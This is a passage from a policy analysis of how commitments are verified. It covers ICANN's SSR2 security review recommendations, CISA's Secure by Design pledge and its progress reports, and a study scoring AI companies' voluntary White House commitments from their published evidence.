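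The team answered that an appendix described the gaps it had found and linked each one to a new recommendation. That was a reasonable answer for the fourth recommendation. The fifth asked ICANN to maintain effective working arrangements with other organisations, and the team had written that it could not assess whether those relationships were functional. Its "partial" verdict on the fifth mostly reflected missing evidence, and a separate category for items that nobody could assess would have been more accurate.

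Other groups blamed the staff. The Business Constituency, which represents companies that use the internet, said that ICANN had "incorrectly represented these recommendations as implemented". Its *BC comment on SSR2 Report* (2020) added that two other review teams, on different subjects, had also found many earlier recommendations unfinished despite the staff's claims. This makes it less likely that the SSR2 team was simply too strict, although the recommendations in the other reviews may have been just as vague.

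### The suspension

The board suspended the SSR2 team in October 2017, and the team resumed work in June 2018. Because the bylaw makes the board responsible for arranging the review, the board was able to stop the people reviewing the organisation it governs. During the suspension, the heads of ICANN's community groups tried to sort out the team's future, and in February 2018 they reported the results of a survey of the team's members, according to ICANNWiki.

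The team also lost some of its evidence because of the pause. In August 2017 a member had asked the staff to explain inconsistencies between ICANN's documents on its security relationships. By the time the staff asked for concrete examples, nobody could work out exactly what the question had meant, and someone noted in the working file that it dated from before the pause. The team's final report came out on 25 January 2021, more than eight years after the board had accepted the SSR1 list.

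### A second list, with tests attached

The team tried to make its own recommendations easier to check. It wrote 63 of them in 24 groups, following the SMART criteria where it could, and gave each group one test for whether ICANN had implemented the recommendations and another for whether they had been effective. For example, the disaster recovery group counts as implemented when ICANN has documented and audited its plans and has a working site outside North America. It counts as effective when ICANN can demonstrate how it would handle an incident affecting all of the United States or North America.

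These recommendations distinguish outputs from outcomes, which none of the lists in the earlier cases did consistently, but some of the effectiveness tests only measure another output. The recommendations on enforcing ICANN's contracts with registries and registrars count as implemented when audits happen regularly, and as effective when ICANN has completed an audit and reported on it. ICANN could pass both tests without reducing the number of domain names that criminals use.

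The bylaws give the board six months to act on a review, and it acted on this one on 22 July 2021, three days before the deadline. It approved 13 recommendations, rejected 16 and put the other 34 in a "pending" category until it had more information. ICANN's *SSR2 Review* lists what happened to them.

| Date of board decision | Approved | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 13 | 34 | 16 |
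| May 2022 | 14 | 31 | 18 |
| November 2022 | 23 | 10 | 30 |
| September 2023 | 24 | 1 | 38 |
| December 2024 | 25 | 0 | 38 |

The board met its deadline by marking 34 recommendations, more than half the list, as "pending." It took almost three and a half more years to decide on them, approving 12 and rejecting 22.

The board published its reasons for each decision, which makes it more accountable than the governments in the earlier cases, most of which could ignore a recommendation without comment. Its approach was also more informative than in 2012, when it accepted every recommendation at once and the disagreement emerged only years later. But by March 2024 the board had rejected 38 of the 63 SSR2 recommendations (60%), an unusually high share compared with eight of the 72 (11%) from the three other reviews that ICANN was tracking.

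### Recommendations "as written"

The board judged recommendations as written, so rejecting one could lead it to reject others. The second group asked ICANN to appoint an executive-level chief security officer, and the board refused. Four more recommendations mentioned that post or had success criteria that depended on it, and three of those were about making the security budget more transparent. ICANN (2022) quotes the board's worry about accepting recommendations whose "implementation can never be deemed successful or effective".

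The team caused this problem itself, because its test required ICANN to move all the relevant functions and budget items under a new executive, even though an organisation can publish a clear security budget without one. The board therefore put the four recommendations on hold and had the staff ask the team's "implementation shepherds" whether ICANN could carry them out in some other way. The shepherds were former members who stayed on to explain what the team had meant.

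The staff asked whether ICANN's existing financial plans, on which the public could already comment, met the purpose of two of the budget recommendations. In June 2022 the shepherds replied that the plans did not. They wanted to see the cost of each security activity, and said that ICANN's "broad statements" provided no transparency. The staff nevertheless decided that the two recommendations could succeed without the new post and that ICANN was already carrying them out. They proposed that the board approve both as "fully implemented", and in November 2022 the board approved them. It rejected the other two.

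Some outsiders agreed with the staff, including the registrars' group, which said it was unclear what was wrong with the existing public consultation on the budget. But the staff marked as completed two recommendations that the team had rated high priority, after the team's representatives had said that ICANN was not doing what the team had asked. A similar disagreement had arisen over SSR1, although this time the staff had heard the objection before they closed the items.

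The rules for completing a recommendation are also looser than the rules for accepting one. The board could refuse a recommendation because of its exact wording, but ICANN's staff count one as "complete" when they consider its intent "implemented or addressed" and have documents to show it.

### What rejection does to the completion rate

ICANN's quarterly reports on the reviews measure completion as a share of the recommendations the board has approved. At the end of March 2024, the staff had completed 16 of the 24 approved SSR2 recommendations, or 67%, up from two of 14 in June 2022. The GAO would measure completion as a share of all 63 SSR2 recommendations, which gives 25% for March 2024.

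The difference is much larger for some subjects than for others. The table groups the recommendations by section of the team's report, using March 2024 figures.

| Subject | Recommended | Approved | Complete | Share of approved | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to SSR1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ICANN's own security | 21 | 11 | 9 | 82% | 43% |
| Contracts and domain abuse | 25 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 20% |
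| The wider domain name system | 16 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 13% |
| **All** | **63** | **24** | **16** | **67%** | **25%** |

ICANN had a 100% completion rate on contracts and abuse (which includes using domain names for fraud and malware) because the board had rejected 20 of the 25 recommendations, the ones most likely to put new demands on registries and registrars. The board may have been right to reject many of them. The registrars' group had warned that several would have the staff making policy, which is the community's job under ICANN's rules. But someone who saw only the completion rate would think this was the team's most successful subject, when it was the one on which the board had rejected the most recommendations.

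The team's members had rated each recommendation's priority in a poll. Of the recommendations in the first ten groups, they rated 19 as high priority, and the board rejected ten of those.

The completed items also vary in how much they changed. ICANNWiki reports that one was complete once staff had linked to a manual from a web page about the emergency operators that take over from a failed registry. Another asked ICANN to set up a security management system and have a third party audit and certify it, which continued the argument over the ninth SSR1 recommendation. Staff marked it complete in early 2024, and wrote in ICANN's *SSR2 Recommendations 5.1-5.2* that ICANN uses the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency, as its management system. Adopting a framework does not by itself provide an audit or a certificate, so a later review team would need to check who had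 audited the system and against what standard.

The last pending recommendation asked ICANN for a way to measure name collisions, which happen when a new public domain ending matches a name that a private network already uses, so that traffic goes to the wrong place. *SSR2 Pending Recommendation 17.1* (2024) records that the board approved it "as fully implemented" in December 2024. The work was substantial and matched what the team had wanted. However, the advisory committee on security had published its first study of the problem in June 2020, seven months before the team's final report, and would probably have continued without the recommendation. Counting it brings the total to at least 17 of the 25 approved recommendations (68%), or 27% of the full list.

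The first SSR2 recommendation asked ICANN to review the SSR1 recommendations again and make a new plan to finish them. The SSR2 team itself gave this a low priority. ICANN's *SSR2 Implementation* (2022) shows that a community group then put it in the lowest of four priority levels. Staff had still not completed it in March 2024. The finding that none of the 28 SSR1 recommendations was finished therefore had little visible consequence for anyone at ICANN.

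### Why there is no third review yet

A third review team would have had to check the staff's account of the SSR2 recommendations. But on 3 May 2026 the board approved a change to the bylaws that temporarily paused the duty to start some reviews, according to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures ahead of 2026* (2026). The reasons were overlapping reviews, the workload on volunteers and delays in carrying out earlier recommendations. The board had already postponed the next review of ICANN's accountability and transparency, according to ICANN (2025), and had set up a group to redesign the whole review system.

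The SSR2 review took about four years from the start of the team's work to its final report, and the board needed almost four more to decide on every recommendation. A new review team might have spent much of its time on items that the staff had barely started. But the pause removes the only required outside check on the staff's completion figures, and slow implementation is a reason to check those figures more closely.

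ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), which the redesign group published for comment in June, proposed ending the separate compulsory review of security. Security could still come up in the accountability review, which would take place every five years. Two years after the board acted on each accountability review, ICANN would also ask its community groups whether they wanted a separate review, with the topic alternating between security and domain registration data. ICANN would therefore ask about a security review roughly once every ten years, and the review would go ahead only if at least five of the seven main community groups endorsed it.

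Some of the proposals would fix problems that the SSR reviews exposed. A review team would stay in place until the board had acted on its report, and a separate team of community members would oversee the work that followed. Those members could challenge the staff's reading of a recommendation during that work, instead of discovering the disagreement years later.

Another proposal could make follow-up harder. A committee would screen topics for the separate reviews and exclude any that were part of recommendations "under current consideration or implementation". If the committee applied that rule strictly, security reviewers could not examine the subject of a recommendation, or ask why work on it was taking so long, until the staff had finished with it.

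## The Secure by Design pledge for software makers

The US cyber agency CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge on 8 May 2024, as part of a campaign to make software companies do more of the security work that falls on their customers. ICANN's staff eventually had to defend their claims to a team of outsiders, but the software makers that signed the pledge don't have to.

The pledge has seven goals, all for business software. Signers promise to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also promise to reduce default passwords, which come preset and identical on every copy of a product, and to make at least one class of security flaw rarer. The other goals are to get customers to install more security updates, publish a policy that protects outside researchers who report flaws, keep accurate public records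 of flaws, and give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as activity logs.

When CISA launched the *Secure by Design Pledge*, it announced that signers would work to "demonstrate measurable progress" within a year. The pledge's terms are softer, since a signer promises only a "good-faith effort to work towards" the goals and decides for itself how to meet them. It can start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. A company that makes measurable progress "should" document it in public, while one that makes none is only "encouraged" to tell CISA what it tried. A signer that had published nothing after a year could therefore fail an assessment based on the launch announcement, but it would be hard to show from the terms that the company had broken its word.

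The companies had a say in this wording. CISA first wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In The Record's interview *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the campaign, said the goals had to be ambitious but also something "companies felt comfortable committing to".

### Many signatures, few reports

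| Date | Signers | Public evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 68 | None due yet |
| November 2024 | 248 | "Maybe 15 or so" concrete reports, by Cable's estimate |
| April to June 2025 | About 300 in April | Ten companies on CISA's progress page in June |

The April figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*. Cybersecurity Dive reported "more than 250" in the same week, so the exact number is uncertain.

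Fifteen reports from 248 signers is about 6%, but the other signers had not missed a deadline, because each company has a year from signing and no company's year had ended by November 2024. By June 2025, the year had ended for the 68 launch signers. Five of them, or 7%, were among the ten companies on CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* (Amazon Web Services, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Microsoft).

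However, the page understated how many companies had reported progress. It did not list Tenable, Trend Micro or Vanta, all launch signers. Bugcrowd, another launch signer, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, had praised all three for publishing their progress. The page also did not list Okta or Sophos, whose security chiefs had described their companies' progress to journalists.

Judging by their titles, some of the linked pages also fell short of a progress report. One of Rubrik's two links was an announcement that the company had adopted the pledge, and one of Microsoft's was a notice telling customers to turn on MFA by a certain date. CISA gave the companies no status or score, and stated on the page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

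### Convener and arbiter

Under the plan Cable had described for holding signers to account, CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because it wanted customers to see who had kept their promises. One web page would link to every progress report, so that a company with nothing to show after a year would stand out. CISA would also ask a civil-society organisation to judge the signers' progress. Cable said this was more because the agency did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter" than to save resources.

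CISA had good reason not to grade the signers in public. It needed companies to keep signing up, and a harsh verdict on the first 68 could have discouraged others. The agency also worked with signers in private, at regular technical meetings that about 150 people attended under a rule of anonymity. Because it depended on companies to speak frankly in those meetings, it was badly placed to judge them publicly.

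But there is no sign that CISA appointed a judge. It also does not appear to have published its own reports, which Cable had promised would combine its data on the measurable goals with lessons from the companies' accounts.

The remaining part of the plan, which relied on readers noticing which companies had not reported, had two practical faults besides the missing reports. CISA kept the signers and the progress reports on separate pages, so a reader had to compare the two lists to find the companies without reports. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists names without signing dates, so a reader could not tell whose year was over, except for the launch signers, whom CISA had named in a press release.

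About six months after the launch, Bugcrowd warned of "a troubling accountability gap" and said the pledge could become a box-ticking exercise. It asked CISA for an annual progress report naming companies that lagged behind. Bugcrowd sells help with one of the seven goals, so it gains if signers feel pressure, but it was also asking for scrutiny of itself.

The campaign soon lost its three leaders. Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April, during wider cuts at the agency. Bridget Bean, the acting director, said that CISA's approach to Secure by Design would "evolve". A month earlier, the trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity, though it did not mention the campaign. One person familiar with the pledge told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge with limited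 resources, "essentially shuttering it".

The pledge stayed open and the list grew to 367 signers by July 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an article for software buyers by the security firm Bright Defense. In November 2024, CISA planned to toughen the pledge in its second year by requiring signers to drop some of the "bad practices" in a new government guide. But the seven goals were unchanged in July 2026, and Bright Defense noted that signers could still use different baselines, metrics and product ranges.

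Lord and Zabierek moved in July 2025 to the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the Ransomware Task Force (MeriTalk, *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*). On 9 November 2026 they launched their own nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) set out to "measure the state of software security", but they did not promise to score the pledge's signers. If they did score them, they would be judging the results of a campaign they had led, much as CSC 2.0 grades the Solarium Commission's recommendations. Unlike CISA, they would not need companies' goodwill to recruit more signers.

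### Which goals an outsider can check

Some of the goals would have been much easier to assess than others. Cable said there was public data on two of them, the policies for reporting flaws and the public records of flaws. For default passwords and classes of flaw, he said, CISA would rely mostly on what companies published.

| Goal | What an outsider can check | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
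| Policy for reporting flaws | Whether it exists and what it promises | How the company treats people who use it |
| Public records of flaws | Whether each record is complete | Flaws it found and never recorded |
| Default passwords | Whether a new product comes with one | How many customers still use one |
| Classes of flaw | Trends in the public records | Flaws it found and fixed before release |
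| MFA | Whether the product requires it | The share of users who have it |
| Security updates | Whether updates install automatically | The share of customers who are up to date |
| Evidence of intrusions | Which logs customers get, and at what price | How often the logs have exposed a break-in |

Checking the first goal in the table takes little more than a web browser. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) reports such a check on the 40 companies in Germany's DAX share index, which were not part of the pledge. Half of them had a public channel for reporting flaws in 2023, and 37 (92.5%) had one by January 2025. Seven of the 17 companies that had added one offered only a file with contact details, not a full programme. CISA's goal is stricter than either count, since the policy must also authorise testing and rule out legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Because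 the German share rose without the pledge, an equally fast rise among signers might not have been due to the pledge.

### Counting flaw types

Each known flaw in a product can have an entry in a shared public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CISA wants signers to include a standard code for the type of flaw in every record so that customers and researchers can see which mistakes a company keeps making. Cable called this by far the highest priority within the pledge's goal on CVE records, after filing the records themselves.

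To calculate the share, the scorer divides the number of records that state a flaw type by the total number of records for the company's products over a year. The same calculation for the year before the company signed gives a baseline. For comparison, *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found that 25% of the records in the US government's vulnerability database lacked a flaw type, as did 42% of those in the database of the software company Red Hat.

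The count must also separate the company's work from other people's. Many software makers write the first version of their own records as "numbering authorities", of which there were 458 in mid-2025, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). But CISA can add data to records that others wrote, so a company could otherwise get credit for a field that CISA filled in.

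CISA also asks for accurate codes, which takes more work to check. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) compared the government database's flaw types with other evidence for 15,556 flaws in open-source software and found that the share contradicting the evidence had grown since 2017. Honest scorers can also disagree. The government's and Red Hat's databases gave different types for 44% of the flaws that both had classified, sometimes because one used a broader category than the other.

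In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 records in the year before it signs the pledge and 250 in the year after. In each year, a careful reader finds that one in ten of the company's own codes is wrong.

| What the scorer counts | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flaw type in the record | 150 of 200 (75%) | 240 of 250 (96%) | +21 points |
| Types the company entered itself | 140 of 200 (70%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | +10 points |
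| Types it entered itself and got right | 126 of 200 (63%) | 180 of 250 (72%) | +9 points |

The company has improved on every count, but more than half of the rise in the top row came from other people adding missing types. The company could also have reached 100% in that row by not filing the ten records that still lacked a type, but its customers would then have known less. A scorer therefore needs to track the number of records as well as the share. CISA warned that this number may rise at first when a company takes the pledge seriously, so a fall is not necessarily good news.

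Judging whether a company has filed enough vulnerability records is harder. The goal covers, at a minimum, critical and high-impact flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already using. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, and *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* shows Microsoft giving different scores to flaws with the same description.

A good result would not prove that the pledge had worked. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, was already giving flaw types before it signed. Microsoft started in January 2024, four months before the pledge launched, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. The share of flaws published with a type would probably change little for either company after it signed.

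CISA could have published these figures for every signer without asking the companies for anything. It sponsors the CVE programme, though it nearly let the contract lapse in April 2025. Cable said in 2024 that the agency was working on this measurement internally. In September 2026 it released a plan to improve the quality of the records. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck responded that many of the suggested measures "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly" (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Tom Alrich, who works on a standard for identifying software, objected that the plan would do nothing about the growing share of records without a machine-readable code for the affected product, which the pledge had also asked signers to provide.

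### What the companies reported

For MFA and security updates, the public depends on the companies' own numbers. The accounts that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Fortinet gave The Record after six months differ in how useful they are to readers.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time. But AWS did not give its total number of customers, so outsiders can't work out what share used MFA before or after. The count also began a month before the pledge. AWS started requiring MFA for administrator accounts in July, so at least some of the new users had no choice. But CISA may have hoped companies would introduce such requirements.

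Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices. Its security chief, Carl Windsor, said that this "has measurably increased the uptake of security patches by customers", but gave no figure. If Fortinet measured the increase, it had uptake figures from before and after the change. A statement such as "Before the change, 40% of these devices had the latest update within a month, and afterwards 75% did" (the figures are invented) would have let customers judge the result and compare it with those of other suppliers.

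Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported that 91% of administrators used MFA and set a target of 100% for administrators of its workforce product. It gave no earlier figure for comparison, but a later report could show whether the share changed.

All of these would probably satisfy CISA, whose examples of acceptable evidence for MFA include both statistics over time and a blog post describing progress. The freedom to choose also makes it hard to interpret claims of completion. Sophos told The Record in November 2024 that it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense, it reported progress on all seven but had not fully met them all. Both statements may be true, because the company decides how far beyond the core requirements to go.

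### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

In April 2024, a month before the pledge, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's hosted email service the previous year and read the messages of senior American officials. The Department of Homeland Security had set up the board in 2022, with members from government and industry, to investigate major cyber incidents. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and made recommendations to the company, other cloud providers and the government.

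Microsoft accepted the recommendations. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, answered questions about the failures from a House committee. No signer seems to have faced anything similar over the pledge. The board also made later review easier by establishing what went wrong. A reviewer could check whether the same attack would still succeed, whereas the pledge provides only general goals.

Microsoft reported on its own progress, as the pledge's signers did, through the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it had started in 2023. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the programme "a beacon of proactive security" in her *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. According to Bright Defense, Microsoft reported in April 2025 that its most urgent security work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That figure measures effort, not what the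 work produced, and it does not show whether the email service is now harder to break into.

Microsoft began publishing records of critical flaws in its cloud in June 2024 and requiring MFA for several cloud services that October. It could credit these outputs to the pledge, to the board or to neither. For example, it also completed improvements to customers' logs that it had laid out in October 2023, before the pledge or the board's report existed.

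The board could have investigated further, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were looking into the Salt Typhoon intrusions at telecommunications companies. That left Microsoft's customers and Congress to assess the company's account. Customers can confirm that they receive the extra logs, but not whether Microsoft has kept its 2023 promise to halve the time it takes to fix flaws in its cloud, since only Microsoft knows when it learned of each flaw.

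## White House AI commitments scored from public evidence

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, ten months before CISA's pledge. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments were broader than CISA's pledge, which asked software makers to document their progress in public, but nobody asked the AI companies to report on most of their commitments. The White House set up no monitoring and set no penalty for breaking them.

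In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
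| Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |

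Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. That row has two averages because the researchers scored Palantir in two ways.

The commitments that companies signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

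### Turning promises into yes-or-no questions

The commitments did not specify how much testing or sharing would be enough, so Wang and colleagues based each indicator on a phrase from the text. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers turned these promises into four indicators and wrote a criterion for each. To meet the trust and safety criterion, a company had to name a team responsible for this work and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

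The researchers then gathered each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies. For each company and indicator, they also ran a query through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it returned. They used only what the companies had published, not journalism or leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1.

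A company earned one point if the evidence met the criterion and zero if it did not. A zero could therefore mean that the documents fell short or that the researchers found none.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but if both scorers had awarded points at random at the average rate, they would still have agreed about half the time. The team also refined its criteria as disagreements came up, so a new pair of scorers might agree more often.

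The reasons for every score are public, so readers can judge how strict the scoring was. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point, because nothing showed that they had covered misuse, risks to society and national security. OpenAI lost the point for trust and safety because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Some decisions look inconsistent. Google earned the point for limiting access to weights with a general statement that only necessary staff have access. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools but got zero, on the grounds that infrastructure is not the same as weights.

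### Who scored well

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues gave the average score as 52% in the abstract on the proceedings website, 54% in the abstract of the published paper and 53.3% in the body of that paper. Only the last figure matches their full grid of scores, 256 points out of 480.

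Counting every indicator equally also makes some commitments count much more than others. The commitment on public reporting supplies seven of the 30 points, while the one on protecting model weights supplies three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since joining the forum was enough to earn the points for two information-sharing indicators. Without those two indicators, the gap would still be about 30 percentage points.

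A high score does not mean that the commitments changed a company's behavior. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, and some of their evidence is older. Meta's two points for helping with society's challenges rest on pages from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a page from 2019. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which companies would have wanted to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they would not have done without it.

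The indicators also give full credit to weak versions of an action. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety efforts. He said that the companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but these excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft still received both points for outside reporting, and Google and Meta received one each. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including them.

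Excluding journalism from the evidence can hide failures as well as successes. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI's 100% score on red-teaming was for a different model, but the scoring rules would have excluded the report even if it had been about that model. An expert giving a letter grade could have taken the report into account.

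### Passing by default

The commitment on marking AI-made content has by far the highest average, 92%. Fourteen companies scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75% and Apple scored zero. But eight of the fourteen did not make models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to mark and received all four points by default.

Those eight companies' automatic passes contributed 32 of the 59 points behind the 92%. Amazon also automatically got the point for marking sound, because its flagship models produced only text, images and video. Without those 33 points, the companies earned 26 of the remaining 31, or 84%, the figure Wang and colleagues give for the eight companies with such models. Counting "does not apply" as a failure would have given 26 points out of 64, or 41%.

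The researchers acknowledged this effect for watermarking. It also affects the averages for protecting weights, which the paper reports inconsistently. Palantir mostly builds software on top of other companies' models, so the detailed tables give it all three points by default, which produces an average of 23% with ten companies at zero. The abstract gives 17% with eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. The lower figure is more informative because it excludes the points Palantir received by default.

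Dropping the default points from both commitments changes how the companies compare.

| Company | Score in the full grid | Default points | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| IBM | 16 of 30 (53%) | 4 | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Palantir | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Adobe | 11 of 30 (37%) | 0 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Inflection | 11 of 30 (37%) | 4 | 7 of 26 (27%) |
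| **All 16 companies** | **256 of 480 (53%)** | **36** | **220 of 444 (50%)** |

Excluding commitments that do not apply to a company barely changes the overall average, but Palantir falls from ten points above Adobe to seven below it. Half of Palantir's points came from promises that did not apply to it, while Adobe made image models and had to mark their output. The original scores kept these inapplicable promises in the denominator, whereas ICANN's completion rate rose because its board had removed the recommendations it disliked from the denominator.

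Wang and colleagues conclude that the White House should not have asked companies with such different businesses to make the same promises. Until governments tailor commitments to companies, a "not applicable" category would solve the scoring problem.

### When silence means inaction

The main objection to the study is that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it. The companies never promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting. They also have a good reason not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, since those details could help someone steal them.

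A company's silence about a practice is strong evidence that it lacks the practice only if a company that had it would probably mention it in public. Suppose that half of 200 companies have a programme to detect insider threats, and that one in five of those mentions it in public. Of the 180 silent companies, 80 have a programme, so a silent company has a 44% chance of having one, barely below the 50% that an outsider would have guessed before looking. Now suppose that half of the companies run bug bounties and that 95% of those advertise them. Of the 105 silent companies, only five have a bounty, or about 5%.

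The zeros for outside reporting are therefore much stronger evidence of inaction than the zeros for protecting weights. Companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, since researchers can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. Eight companies scored zero, which Wang and colleagues found surprising.

The researchers accept that companies may be keeping promises out of public view. They reply that the commitments were public, that companies have said they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They also point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on access to their models. Other companies could do the same without revealing much, because a thief who knows that a programme exists does not thereby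 know how to get past it.

This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The abstract overstates the result by describing the scores on model weights as "systemically poor performance". The scores show that 11 companies had published nothing that met the criteria.

A confidential audit could distinguish between the two possibilities. An auditor bound to secrecy could count the employees who can copy the weights, test whether an unusual download sets off an alarm, and publish only whether the company passed each indicator. The GAO already publishes the number of its sensitive recommendations to an agency without describing the weaknesses. The auditor could also catch companies whose staff ignore their published policies, which a study of public documents will miss. But the company would have to agree to the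 audit, and the public would have to trust the auditor.

### What companies said when somebody asked

Asking the companies directly is an easier way to find out what their silence means. Melissa Heikkilä did so for MIT Technology Review in 2024, and all of the first seven signatories except Inflection replied. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on elections, or both. It later published their emails, including Amazon's, which Schrantz (2025) wrote.

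The answers about model weights varied widely. Inflection wrote that it encrypted its weights and that only authorised staff who had passed extra background checks could handle them. If true, this would probably have earned Inflection two of the three points, the same score as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Wang and colleagues had given it zero, but the email came two weeks after their cut-off and Inflection had not published the information. Google described its general security framework and an industry coalition without mentioning insider threats. Amazon wrote mostly about protecting customers' data. Palantir said it had "limited exposure" because building such models was not a core part of its business.

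Of these four replies, only Inflection's gives a strong reason to think that a low score on securing model weights reflected silence rather than inaction. Google and Amazon may have had programmes they did not want to discuss, but they passed up a chance to confirm that those programmes existed.

Inflection's email also shows the opposite error. The company wrote that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system, although it had scored 100% for watermarking by default. It had not broken its commitment, because its flagship models produced only text. A reader who saw only the two scores would have thought that Inflection was excellent at marking content and did nothing to protect its weights, and both impressions would probably have been wrong.

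The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates the promises that 27 companies made at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center did not publish ratings of the White House answers.

The companies had three chances to report on the accord's eight commitments. When Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, 85% provided some information. Fewer than half used either of the other two chances, a progress page on the accord's website and the Brennan Center's request, which drew 12 replies. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. Companies were much more likely to answer Warner than the Brennan Center, although he had no power to punish them over a voluntary accord.

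Reviewers at the Brennan Center (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported. They accepted every claim without checking it and gave each company its best rating from the three reports. A "met" therefore meant only that the company had described its actions fully and specifically. Google received a "met" for public education by citing, among other things, a €25 million contribution to fact-checking and media literacy. X, the social media platform, addressed only part of its commitments on detecting AI content and said that its safety teams "remain alert", without describing what they did. The reviewers also noted that Adobe, which had a perfect score for watermarking from Wang and colleagues, preferred to label content at its source because it did not think detection tools worked well enough. Adobe named no specific collaborators in one of its reports, they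 found.

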